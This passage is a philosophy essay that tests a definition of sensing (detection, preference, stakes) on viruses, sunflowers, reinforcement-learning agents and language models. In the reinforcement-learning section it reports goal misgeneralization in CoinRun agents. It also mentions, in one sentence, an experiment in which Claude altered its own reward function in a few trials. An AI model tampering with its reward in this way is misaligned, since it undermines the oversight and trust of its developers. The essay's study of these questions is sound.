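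The parts of a virus particle don't rebuild one another, and in cool, clean surroundings the particle can last a long time without doing anything. Soria Ruiz, Ziebert and Kulić (2021), in *The Physics of Self-Rolling Viruses*, call the binding and cutting by influenza's spikes "viral surface metabolism". But this reaction only moves the particle. It doesn't make or repair spikes, so it lacks the part of metabolism that matters here.

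Inside a cell, the phage's genes help produce proteins that copy those same genes. But the cell supplies the energy, the raw materials and the ribosomes, and in lysis the phage destroys the system that was producing it. Dormancy comes closer to self-maintenance. The phage lambda stays dormant because a repressor protein shuts down the genes for lysis and promotes the repressor's own production. The repressor also blocks infection by other lambda phages, which protects the host. One could count the dormant phage as a working part of the bacterium, but then the stake would belong to the bacterium.

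Reproduction is the main difficulty for the self-maintenance account. A female octopus stops eating while she guards her eggs and usually dies around the time they hatch. Her guarding plainly has a function, yet it doesn't maintain her. A phage that bursts its host is a more extreme case, because lysis benefits only the phage's descendants.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, reply by extending the organisation beyond a single lifetime. If parent and offspring belong to one continuing organisation, then guarding eggs helps to maintain it, just as a heartbeat does. This accounts for the octopus, but it may also include the virus, since a line of phages continues from host to host with the help of arbitrium. A defender can answer that each octopus in its line runs its own metabolism, while no phage does. That answer seems right,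 but it relies again on the single organism, which the reply had moved beyond. A critic could add that if the account explains a part by what it did for earlier generations, it is hard to distinguish from the selection account.

The influenza particle fails the three-part definition on either account of stakes because it fails on detection. For the arbitrium phage, the answer depends on the account. The phage senses the peptide on the selection account if we also accept the generous reading of preference. On the self-maintenance account, as it applies to single organisms, the phage doesn't sense the peptide because it has no stake of its own. The bacterium around it does have a stake, but early in an outbreak AimR's response makes that bacterium more likely to burst. So the cell contains a working detector that doesn't help the cell survive or, on this account, benefit anything else with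 a stake.

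## The sunflower

Unlike the phage, a sunflower has a metabolism, and botanists can measure what it loses by facing the wrong way. A young sunflower follows the sun from east to west during the day, then swings back overnight to face east before sunrise. Botanists call this solar tracking, or heliotropism. When the plant flowers, it stops tracking and its head stays facing roughly east.

### How the stem turns

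Some plants track the sun with pulvini, specialised joints that work as motors. Sunflowers have none, so they turn by growing. *Circadian regulation of sunflower heliotropism, floral orientation, and pollinator visits* (Atamian, Creux et al., 2016) reports that the east side of the stem grows faster by day, which tips the top of the plant westward. At night the west side grows faster and tips it back. Mutants that make too little gibberellin, a growth hormone, have very short stems and do not visibly track the sun. When sprayed with gibberellin, they grew taller and tracked it. As the hormone wore off, growth and tracking declined together.

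The two sides need not differ by much. If one side of a stem of thickness *d* outgrows the other by Δ*L*, the stem bends through an angle, in radians, of

θ = Δ*L*/*d*.

A stem 10 millimetres thick swings through 20 degrees when one side grows about 3.5 millimetres more than the other. To reverse that swing overnight, the west side has to outgrow the east by about 0.44 millimetres an hour in an eight-hour summer night, but only 0.29 in a twelve-hour autumn night. Atamian and colleagues found that sunflowers turn faster on shorter nights, and in both seasons they face fully east just before dawn.

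Botanists long assumed that solar tracking was a form of phototropism, the bending of a plant towards a lamp or a window. When blue light strikes one side of a stem, it activates phototropins, which are photoreceptors, proteins that absorb light and set off a signal. The signal causes auxin, another growth hormone, to build up on the shaded side. The cells there stretch, and the stem bends towards the light.

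Brooks, Atamian and Harmer (2023), in *Multiple light signaling pathways control solar tracking in sunflowers*, tested this assumption by comparing gene activity on the two sides of the stem. When they lit plants from one side with blue light, genes linked to auxin became more active on the shaded side within an hour. In plants tracking the sun outdoors, these genes were not more active on the faster-growing east side by day, but they were more active on the west side in the evening and early night. The researchers also grew plants in boxes that filtered out most of the blue light or most of the red. Tracking began on the first day in every box, and more than three-quarters of the plants kept a clear daily rhythm, so tracking probably relies on several kinds of photoreceptor. The evidence about auxin is weaker, because a hormone can also act on existing proteins without changing gene activity.

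### The clock behind the night-time swing

The swing back to the east depends on the plant's circadian clock, a network of genes that regulate one another in a cycle of about a day. Atamian and colleagues moved potted plants from a field to a chamber with constant light directly overhead. For several days the plants still leaned west during what would have been day and east during what would have been night, though the swings gradually shrank.

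In another experiment, four blue lamps came on in turn to imitate the sun's path. On a 24-hour cycle, the plants began turning back towards the first lamp as soon as the last one went off. When the experimenters lengthened the cycle to 30 hours, the night-time movement became erratic, and it recovered when they returned to 24 hours. If the plants had only been timing their movement from when the lights went off, they would probably have moved normally on both schedules.

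The simpler explanation, that bent stems tend to straighten, does not seem to fully explain the sunflower's movement, although Brooks and colleagues did find that plants lit from one side in the morning began to bend away from the light after about ten hours. Straightening would bring a stem upright, not over to the east, and would not keep it swinging for days under an overhead light. The activity of genes linked to straightening also differed only slightly between the two sides of solar-tracking stems.

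The clock also helps to explain why mature heads face east. Young plants bend more in response to blue light early in the day than to the same light later. As stem growth slows before flowering, the plant turns less toward the west each afternoon but still returns east by morning, until it faces east all day.

### Detection and preference in the sunflower

Ordinary phototropism passes the test for detection. In the 1920s the Dutch botanist Frits Went cut the tips off oat seedlings and placed a block of jelly containing auxin on one side of each stump. The seedlings bent away from the block in the dark, just as they would have bent towards a light on the opposite side.

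Solar tracking is harder to test because botanists don't yet know which internal state to change. Gibberellin is not a good candidate. It enables a dwarf plant to track, but nothing suggests that its level varies with the direction of the sun, so its role is closer to fuel than to a signal. Some state inside the plant must still register where the light comes from and alter how the two sides grow, because sunlight doesn't physically push the stem over.

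In 2023 the physicist Imre Derényi suggested that the wind pushes mature sunflower heads to face east. Rajna, Weidinger and Horváth (2025), in *Regional prevailing wind directions cannot explain the global east facing*, checked wind records going back to 1940. Excluding mountains and large bodies of water, the prevailing wind over the growing season blows towards the east in only about 3 per cent of Hungary, 11 per cent of Europe and 14 per cent of the United States. Sunflowers face east in all these places, so the wind can't be the reason.

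The sun's movement provides a daily test for preference, because it reverses the light gradient across the stem between morning and afternoon. Brooks and colleagues raised sunflowers indoors and planted them outside after dark. On their first day in the sun, the plants leaned slightly east in the morning and further west in the afternoon. Their internal clocks could not have determined the direction, since until then their light had come from overhead.

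In the dark, however, the plants did not correct for being turned. At sunset every day for two months, Atamian and colleagues rotated potted sunflowers 180 degrees, so that they faced east. Overnight the plants swung as if nobody had moved them, and at dawn they faced west, away from the rising sun.

When experimenters turn a flowering sunflower so that its mature head faces west, the head doesn't turn back. Some of the younger leaves go on tracking the sun for a while, so only the head fails the test.

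### What facing the wrong way costs

The plants that faced west at dawn had 7.5 per cent less dry mass and 11 per cent less leaf area than the controls. Atamian and colleagues had turned the controls through a full circle each evening, so both groups got the same handling. In a separate experiment they tied stems to stakes. The tied plants had 9.7 per cent less leaf area and 13 per cent less dry mass, though the difference in mass was not quite statistically significant.

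Turning the pots is a better way to scramble a sunflower's alignment with the sunrise than tying its stem. Tying prevents the plant from moving and may harm the stem, whereas turning disrupts only the alignment and leaves the plant's photoreceptors, clock and freedom to bend intact.

The angle of the sunlight may explain why this would matter most early in the day. The light a flat leaf receives from the sun is proportional to the sine of the angle between the leaf and the sun's rays. If the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon and the plant's lean tilts a level leaf by 15 degrees, the leaf gets 57 per cent of the light it would get face-on when it tilts towards the sun, and 9 per cent when it tilts away. With the sun at 60 degrees, the figures are 97 and 71 per cent.

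Tracking may also have drawbacks. According to *The thermal ecology of flowers*, alpine buttercup flowers that followed the sun needed 29 per cent more water than those that didn't, and nobody has measured how much energy tracking takes in any plant. In the sunflower experiments, the net effect of tracking was clearly positive, at least for growth. Although a smaller plant doesn't necessarily die sooner, leaf area determines how much light a plant can use to feed itself, so the sunflower has a stake on the self-maintenance account as well as on the selection account.

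To study reproduction in mature plants, Atamian and colleagues turned half of their sunflowers to face west just before flowering. In the morning, east-facing heads warmed up faster, and pollinators visited them five times as often as west-facing heads. Warming the west-facing heads with portable heaters brought more visitors, but still fewer than the east-facing heads, so warmth is only part of the explanation.

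Creux, Brown and colleagues found in *Flower orientation influences floral temperature, pollinator visits and plant fitness* (2021) that this advantage ends about an hour and a half after sunrise. To test whether it affects reproduction, they surrounded plants that make no pollen with east-facing and west-facing plants of different genetic types, then identified which type had fathered the seeds. The east-facing type fathered significantly more seeds in five of seven trials. Seeds from east-facing heads were also 20 per cent heavier in California, but no heavier in Virginia.

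Rajna and colleagues regard the pollinator explanation as refuted, because Horváth's group found in other field experiments that visits did not depend on which way a head faced. But a longer count could easily miss an advantage this brief, and the evidence from paternity doesn't rely on counting insects. Facing east may have other benefits too. *Sunflower inflorescences absorb maximum light energy if they face east* calculates that an east-facing head absorbs the most light where afternoons are cloudier than mornings. *East‐facing Helianthus annuus has maximal number and mass of kernel‐filled seeds* reports that east-facing heads produce more filled seeds, although Creux and colleagues found no difference in the total number of seeds.

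On this evidence, a flowering head has a stake in which way it faces but no longer turns to change it. The mutant *E. coli* is the opposite case, since it steers towards galactose but gains nothing from it.

### Moving before the light arrives

The definition is hard to apply to the night-time swing, because the plant moves towards where the light will be when there is no difference in light across the stem to detect. Yet this movement caused the measured loss in the turned plants by leaving them facing the wrong way at dawn. Brooks and colleagues also found that more than 70 per cent of the differences in gene activity between the two sides of the stem occurred at night, although only a third of their samples were taken then.

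At night, the plant's clock counts as a detector if the gradient is the change in light over the day, because the clock varies with the daily cycle of light and dark and helps to cause the swing. But the plant doesn't prefer one end of that gradient and can't make dawn come sooner, so the clock isn't enough to show that the plant senses the time. Information about the time also wouldn't be enough to determine which way the plant should lean.

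The direction must come from light the plant received earlier. For the plants under the four lamps, "east" was the end of the row where the first lamp came on. The plants that Brooks and colleagues moved outdoors leaned east before dawn after a single day in the sun. If an experimenter ran the lamps in the opposite order for a few days, we would expect the night-time swing to reverse.

Sensing probably does not have to happen at the moment of movement. Matthen asks whether plants have systems that can start a response to circumstances "as they occur", which seems to leave out the night-time swing. But a bacterium that compares sugar levels over time relies on a record a few seconds old, and Matthen himself describes a much longer delay in pea tendrils, which coil when rubbed in the light but not in the dark. In 1977 M. J. Jaffe rubbed tendrils in the dark and found that they coiled immediately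 when he exposed them to light up to two hours later. It would be strange to say that they had never sensed the rubbing, or that they sensed it only when the light came on.

The sunflower is best described as sensing the direction of light by day and acting on that information at night. After sunset it can't detect that someone has turned its pot, so it keeps turning the wrong way until morning. The definition can allow for this if it requires the internal state to vary with the gradient before the response, but not necessarily during it. A plant that inherited a fixed tendency to lean east would still not meet the definition, because changing the light it received earlier would make no difference.

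A definition of sensing that allows a delay also includes machines. *Performance augmentation of spherical solar distiller using dual-axis sun tracking system* describes a device that purifies water with sunlight. The device compares readings from light sensors on its left and right, turns until they nearly match, and returns to the sunrise position at night. If someone turned its base around after dark, it would presumably face the wrong way at sunrise, like the sunflower. It would then produce a smaller amount of clean water, which would be worse for its owner but not for the device.

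### Growth as movement

The definition requires a stake in which way a system "moves". A sunflower stays in one place, but botanists use the word for more than changes of location. *Transcriptome Analysis Revealed Potential Regulatory Networks Underlying Corolla Movement in Mirabilis jalapa* defines plant movements as changes in the orientation or configuration of organs or their parts. It separates tropic movements, which respond to a directional signal, from autonomous movements, which an internal clock drives. A sunflower seems to combine the two.

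A better reason than botanical usage to count growth as movement is that not counting it would treat similar plants differently. A plant with pulvini turns its leaves by swelling cells on one side of a joint and shrinking them on the other. If growth were excluded, that plant would count as sensing the sun and a sunflower would not, even if both followed it equally well and gained equally from doing so. Growth is irreversible, but that isn't a reason to exclude it, because the lean reverses when the other side of the stem catches up.

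Growth should count as movement only when it changes where a system, or part of it, lies on the gradient or how it faces the gradient. A tree trunk that thickens evenly doesn't meet this condition, because it gets bigger without changing how the tree faces the light. The sunflower stays in place but meets the condition by changing the angle at which the light strikes it.

### Why Matthen denies that plants perceive

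Matthen would say that the sunflower senses but doesn't perceive, because it doesn't sense the sun as distinct from itself. His argument for limiting perception to animals depends on how they move. An animal heading for a distant target may have to go around an obstacle that hides the target, so it must keep track of where the target is. In a 1946 experiment, Edward Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food through a maze, then replaced the maze with straight paths fanning out from the start. The rats chose the path that led directly to the food, or one close to it, though they had never taken either. Matthen takes such shortcuts as evidence of an internal map. He argues that plants only grow through their surroundings, and can do so by responding to the state of their own sensors.

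Paco Calvo and Karl Friston argue that plants predict what is in their surroundings, such as a stream or a herbivore. Matthen replies that a plant may begin a response suited to water before the water arrives, without representing the water as being anywhere.

The turned sunflowers fit his view. If they tracked the sunrise as something outside themselves, we might expect them to adjust for being turned, but they swung relative to their own stems. This suggests that the plant needs only a record of which side of its stem should grow next. The evidence is not conclusive, because people certainly perceive, and yet a sleeper whose bed someone has turned around may also reach for the lamp on the wrong side.

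The three-part definition adds the preference condition to Matthen's account of sensing, but it does not distinguish the rat from the sunflower, since both can meet all three conditions. Distinguishing them requires a second term, such as Matthen's "perceiving".

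## A reinforcement-learning agent whose reward is set from outside

The makers of a thermostat or a solar tracker decide in advance how it will respond to each reading. In reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, the designer instead writes a rule for scoring what the software does, and training adjusts the software's responses until they score well. Since nobody writes the responses, it is less obvious whose preference they express.

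### An agent in a corridor

One example is a simulated corridor of ten cells with a lamp at one end. Brightness rises from 1 in the darkest cell to 10 under the lamp. At the start of each run, the simulation puts the lamp at the left or right end at random and places the agent in one of the other cells.

At every step the agent observes the brightness of its own cell and of the cells on either side, then moves one cell to the left or right. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the brightest cell, which ends the run, and a reward of 0 at every other step. The reward is only a number that the training program uses, and the agent can't consume it.

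The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a small neural network, a program whose output depends on numbers called weights. The policy alone is enough to determine how an agent behaves (Vanderbilt University lecture slides, 2019).

Many training methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each situation. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 10 per cent. After every step, the training program calculates an error,

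δ = *r* + 0.9*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *V*(*s*) is the estimated value of the cell it left, and *V*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the cell it entered.

Early in training, the critic might value a cell of brightness 9 at 0.5. The agent steps from there to the lamp and receives a reward of 1. The run is over, so there is no future reward to add. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the program raises the estimate by a tenth of that, to 0.55. Suppose the agent later steps from brightness 8, which the critic values at 0.2, to brightness 9. It receives no reward, but the error is 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.295, so the estimate for brightness 8 rises to about 0.23. Value thus spreads back from the lamp. If the agent learns to walk straight to the lamp, the estimates settle at 1 for brightness 9, 0.9 for brightness 8 and 0.43 for the darkest cell.

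The same error changes the policy. A positive error makes the action the agent just took more likely in similar situations, and a negative error makes it less likely. In a simple version, the program adds δ(1 − *p*) to the logarithm of the action's odds, where *p* is the probability of taking it. If the agent had an even chance of stepping to the lamp, the error of 0.5 would raise that chance to about 56 per cent.

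### The light gradient and the loss gradient

The agent moves along the corridor's light gradient from cell to cell. The loss gradient is the direction in which the training program changes the network's weights to reduce a measure of how badly the network is doing. Walking left or right doesn't move the agent along the loss gradient.

An agent in training does not also sense the loss gradient, although its weights follow that gradient much as a ball follows the slope of a bowl. Its observations give it no information about the loss. The training program computes the gradient and overwrites the weights directly, so no state inside the policy registers the gradient and then causes the change.

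### The three tests, with and without reward

To test for detection, we can leave the lamp where it is and swap the left and right light readings inside the network. A trained agent will walk away from the lamp, so it passes. An agent at the start of training will probably not pass, because its weights are random and its steps depend little on the light. It has to learn to use the readings, since the lamp keeps changing ends and a policy that ignored the readings would often fail to reach it.

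A trained agent also passes the test for preference. It walks back to the light if we carry it to the dark end, and it turns round if we move the lamp to the other end.

Designers usually freeze an agent's weights when they deploy it. The training program then stops running, so the agent receives no more reward. This doesn't change the results of the first two tests, because the reward was never one of the agent's inputs. The frozen agent still compares the readings on its two sides and walks to the lamp.

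To test for stakes, we can replace the light readings with a recording from another run. The frozen agent wanders and reaches the lamp less often. But its weights stay the same, the program runs for just as long, and it doesn't run short of anything it needs, so it fails the test, as the ordinary thermostat does.

The result is less obvious during training, because the scrambled agent earns less reward and reward affects the weights. But training doesn't always rewrite low-scoring policies and keep high-scoring ones, so it doesn't clearly give a policy a stake in scoring well. Suppose an agent always stays against the dark wall, and the critic values every cell at 0. Each step then produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so training leaves the policy alone. If the agent then reaches the lamp for the first time, the error is 1 and the policy changes. Training changes a policy when the critic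 has misjudged the reward, whether the reward is high or low.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the assumption that learning ends once an agent has found a solution, and favours studying agents that keep adapting. Such an agent would keep receiving reward, but the policy of staying against the dark wall would be as safe as before.

### Where the preference lies

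With a frozen agent, we can change the reward and the policy separately. If we rewrite the scoring rule so that the lamp earns −1, the agent still walks to the lamp. If we instead keep the scoring rule and swap the weights on the left and right readings, the agent walks into the dark. So the preferred direction lies in the trained policy, and the reward helps explain how the policy came to have it.

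Even during training, the preference can change much more slowly than the reward. Suppose a trained agent takes the last step to the lamp with 95 per cent probability, and we reverse the reward. The next time the agent takes that step, it receives −1 instead of the critic's estimate of 1, so the error is −2. Under the rule above, the log-odds fall by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which lowers the probability only to 94.5 per cent. The agent will keep walking to the penalty for many more runs.

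The AI researcher Alex Turner made a general case for separating the two in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not be about reward. He was objecting to a common description of the field, found in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act so as to maximise a numerical reward.

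Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot might later work out what the button does but would still have no reason to press it, because training has strengthened a tendency to seek rubbish rather than button presses. He would call an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The corridor agent can't be one, since it has no information about reward.

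Turner rejects the objection that training must produce agents that aim at reward because it selects agents for high reward. He answers that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training also selects agents that approach red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that aim to do so.

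Turner limits his claim to methods like the one in the corridor, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. On his website, TurnTrout, he has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. He notes that in an experiment that gradually nudged the language model Claude towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

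### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed how far a learned preference can depart from the reward. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, beside a wall.

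When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the right-hand end, the agents usually ignored it and ran to that end anyway. They still dodged monsters skilfully, so they had not lost the ability to play. In a maze game, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The reward had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

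The corridor agent could go wrong in the same way if the lamp were always on the right. Always walking right would then earn as much reward as walking towards the light. If we then moved the lamp to the left, an agent that always walks right would walk into the dark. It would prefer the right-hand end, and swapping its light readings would not change its behaviour. So an agent can earn the full reward for reaching the light without sensing light.

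The preference need not match the critic's estimates either. Langosco and colleagues showed their critic 950 images and found that it gave high values to positions near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but all 114 times that agents reached the wall, they went through it and kept going right. The critic had learned to value the wall, but only the policy controls movement, and it had learned to go right. The test for preference therefore identifies going right as the agent's preference.

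Langosco and colleagues also distinguish a misdirected preference from a lack of preference, using the method of *Agents and Devices*, which compares how well a goal and a fixed rule explain a path. In a small grid, one policy kept going to where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another policy got stuck when they moved its starting point, and its probability of pursuing a goal was about 0.07. This method is close to the displacement test. Their definition also requires the misdirected agent to earn low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never define "low". This omission doesn't affect the test for preference, which depends on where a system goes and not on its score.

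Later work has shown that the problem comes partly from training. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent could then find coins placed anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent reached the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels and a modified agent in 65 per cent, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small lead over the baseline may only reflect its skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

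Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few exceptions in training may not be enough. Suppose the lamp is on the left in one run in a hundred. An agent that always walks right fails only in those runs, so its average reward is within 1 per cent of the best possible, and training may never correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a second program that looks for the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. In the corridor, this program would keep putting the lamp on the left until the agent followed it. They prove that an ideal version of the method prevents the error. In their experiments, existing versions were more reliable than standard training but sometimes failed.

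### The argument from outside specification

The corridor agent failed the test for stakes. Many people would say it failed because someone else wrote its reward. Their argument has three premises.

1. The designer chose the reward.
2. If the designer had reversed the reward's sign, the agent would have been no worse off.
3. If an agent would have been no worse off with the opposite reward, nothing is at stake for it in which way it moves.

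It follows that nothing is at stake for the agent.

The first premise is true of the corridor, but it is not clear why that should matter. The premise might mean that the reward lies outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of notes on the standard model of reinforcement learning, explains that the reward calculation always counts as external because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. But an animal's rewards are also external in this sense, since nobody can decide that burns will stop hurting.

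The agent's boundary is also partly a choice. Abel and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has a standard model of an environment but none of an agent. We could count only the policy as the agent, or add the training program, or include the scoring rule as well. In that last case, the reward would come from inside the agent, but the agent would gain nothing more from reaching the lamp.

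The premise might instead mean that the agent's goals are really the designer's. On this view, every sub-goal an artificial agent forms derives from a human goal. A warehouse robot may learn to keep its battery charged, but only because somebody wants parcels moved.

This is often a good explanation of why an agent has a goal, but a designer's purpose can change at two steps before it reaches the agent. First, the designer has to express it as a reward. Abel and colleagues report that a standard reward can capture a set of preferences only if they satisfy five conditions. One is that any two outcomes must be comparable, which rules out the preferences of a person who can't rank a walk on the beach against breakfast. Second, training has to turn the reward into a policy, and in CoinRun it produced a preference for moving right that nobody had chosen.

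The CoinRun agent came to prefer going right by accident, and reaching the right-hand end did it no good. Nobody chose that goal, yet the agent still had no stake in it, so the designer's choice isn't what deprives an agent of a stake. The argument has to rest on its other premises.

### What reversing the reward would cost

Whether the second premise is true could depend on when we reverse the reward. If we reverse it before training, the agent learns to avoid the lamp, but it runs on the same computer for as long as before, and nothing about it seems worse. Reversing the reward after freezing the weights has no effect.

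The agent's best possible score has fallen from 1 to 0, but this is weak evidence that the agent is worse off, because the score is a poor measure of how well things go for it. If the lamp gave a reward of 1,000 instead of 1, the best policy would be the same, and it would be odd to say that the agent was doing a thousand times better.

A reversal during training is harder to dismiss. *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) identifies valence, the positive or negative quality of an experience, with the goal-relative error that drives learning. On this view, the reversal would hurt the corridor agent because it expects 1 and receives −1. Berg compares a frozen policy to a thermostat, which evaluates but doesn't learn, and concludes that neither feels anything.

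Berg argues that a learner needs to know the direction of its error as well as the size. A negative error has the same structure as feeling bad and plays the same role in learning. He thinks the best explanation is that the two are the same thing, just as heat turned out to be molecular motion. He says anyone who treats them as separate has to explain what the second adds.

The difficulty is that signed errors are very common. The thermostat has one, since the room can be too warm or too cold, so Berg also has to rely on the fact that it doesn't learn. He also says that an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it feels bad, even though it is hardly surprised. In the corridor, an agent that expected −1 and received −1 as the run ended would have an error of −1 − (−1) = 0, so valence can't be just the error in the formula. Berg's answer is that the penalty thwarts one of the agent's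 goals, but we are still trying to settle whether the corridor agent has a goal of its own.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives a reason to accept the second premise. It starts from the puzzle that reward in people would have to be both a simple signal that updates what we have learned and the thing we ultimately aim for. If reward is only the signal we get from things like food, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced the signal, behaviour most people regard as pathological. If reward is success in goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how we acquired them, and that seems to require an earlier aim.

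He solves this by separating the two roles. The signal is evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, just as light on the retina is evidence about distance. The evidence can be misleading, as when something tastes good but is bad for us. In standard reinforcement learning, however, the same number is both the signal and the target. Reversing the corridor reward therefore doesn't mislead the agent, because the agent has no other standard by which the new reward could be wrong.

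An agent with a separate representation of basic value would have such a standard, but this might not be enough to give it a stake. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man, Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and says we could explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world were holy. Similarly, a reward could mislead an artificial agent about what it represents as valuable without making its life worse.

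### The evolution reply

So the second premise seems to hold for the corridor agent. The third premise is the weak one, because the same reasoning would deny stakes to animals. Evolution determined what organisms pursue, and the result could have been different. If sugar had been poisonous to our ancestors, we would probably find it disgusting and be no worse off. It doesn't follow that what we eat makes no difference to us.

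The third premise also fails for people whose rewards another person has set. Hadi's (2026) seminar report, *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, describes Shenhav's observation that in laboratory tasks the experimenter sets both the goal and the reward. Suppose an experimenter pays a volunteer for pressing the left key. The experimenter could have paid for the right key instead, and the volunteer would have been no worse off. But under the actual rule, the volunteer has a stake in which key to press, because the money is worth having.

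It's hard to see why it should matter that a designer has purposes and evolution doesn't, though this is a common rejoinder to the evolution reply. Breeders and trainers choose much of what a guide dog does for someone else's benefit, yet the dog is badly off if it walks in front of a car. And CoinRun shows that an agent can have a goal nobody intended and still have no stake.

If people made their goals their own by departing from what evolution favoured, as another rejoinder holds, then the CoinRun agent's goal is its own too, since it also departed from what its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to humans, who tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

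A better reply is that an organism's rewards can be good or bad for its body, whatever process produced them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) traces reward back through the body's homeostatic set points to evolution. If we reversed a person's tastes and left the body unchanged, the person would enjoy spoiled food, avoid nourishing food and soon become ill. If we reversed only the corridor agent's preference, it would walk into the dark without harm.

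This suggests a simpler argument than the one based on the reward being set from outside. The corridor agent has no stake in reaching the lamp because neither the lamp nor the reward affects how well the agent fares. It does not matter who chose the reward. If a designer tied the reward to something the agent needed, the agent might have a stake even though the reward would still be set from outside.

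Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2023), in *From reinforcement learning to agency*, agree that it doesn't matter whether a system evolved or was engineered when judging its goal-directed behaviour. In their framework, a self is first of all a subject of preferences, which can be as simple as a set point. The corridor agent would therefore have a self, but so would a thermostat, which gains nothing by reaching its set point.

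On the selection account of stakes, the frozen agent could still have a stake in the light, whoever wrote the reward. Training kept the weights that compare left and right because they led earlier versions of the policy to the lamp, which could count as a history of selection. But in CoinRun, the coin and the wall always appeared together during training, so that history doesn't determine which of them the agent is supposed to reach. And as with Davidson's double, a history of selection doesn't determine whether anything can go badly for the system itself.

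### Preferences in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case because they seem to have many preferences that their developers did not choose. Developers first train them to predict text, then train them further, often by reinforcement learning that rewards answers rated highly by people or automatic checks. Their weights do not change during ordinary use.

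In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. In one experiment, task length served as the gradient, and a model could do a certain number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same length of output, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and more capable models showed a larger difference.

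The models also had strong preferences between questions. They almost always favoured what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, which the researchers had worked out backwards from what models write when free to write anything. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types of question was typically large enough that it would choose the favourite 97 per cent of the time. More capable models were less likely to choose in circles, such as by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

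Wang and colleagues think that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, for example, yet the models avoid it. This resembles CoinRun, where agents also acquired a preference that the reward didn't specify. But the models may have learned to avoid tedious work from human writing, which contains many complaints about it. The name "leisure" also implies more than the experiment shows, since a model may favour questions whose answers are the kind of text it is most likely to produce.

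To pass the test for preference, a model would have to make the same choice again after a change in its circumstances. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were largely coherent about the economic content of a choice, but less steady when economically irrelevant features changed.
- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models on choices between the short and long term. Some reversed their answer when the two options swapped places, especially for periods of one to five years.
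- *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found some agreement between what models said they preferred and what they did. But no model's reports about itself stayed consistent when the researchers changed the prompts in ways that kept the meaning.

Wang and colleagues also found that several models strongly favoured whichever option came in a particular position, and had to correct the scores for this.

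Changing the model's task is a larger displacement than changing the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models as they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no such task. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model that treated ten lives in one region as equal to one in another might treat about 25 as equal to one when writing something else.

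On this evidence, language models have some preferences in the functional sense, but mostly broad ones. Their choices shift with context, but so do people's, so this instability doesn't show that the models have no preferences. Still, a result from one setting is weak evidence of a preference that holds across settings.

None of these experiments shows that a model has a stake in what it chooses. Wang and colleagues call the chosen task the model's "stake" because the model has to do it. A person who spends an afternoon sorting words uses up time and energy that could have gone to something else. But a language model with frozen weights starts its next conversation in the same condition whether it did the tedious task or the creative one.

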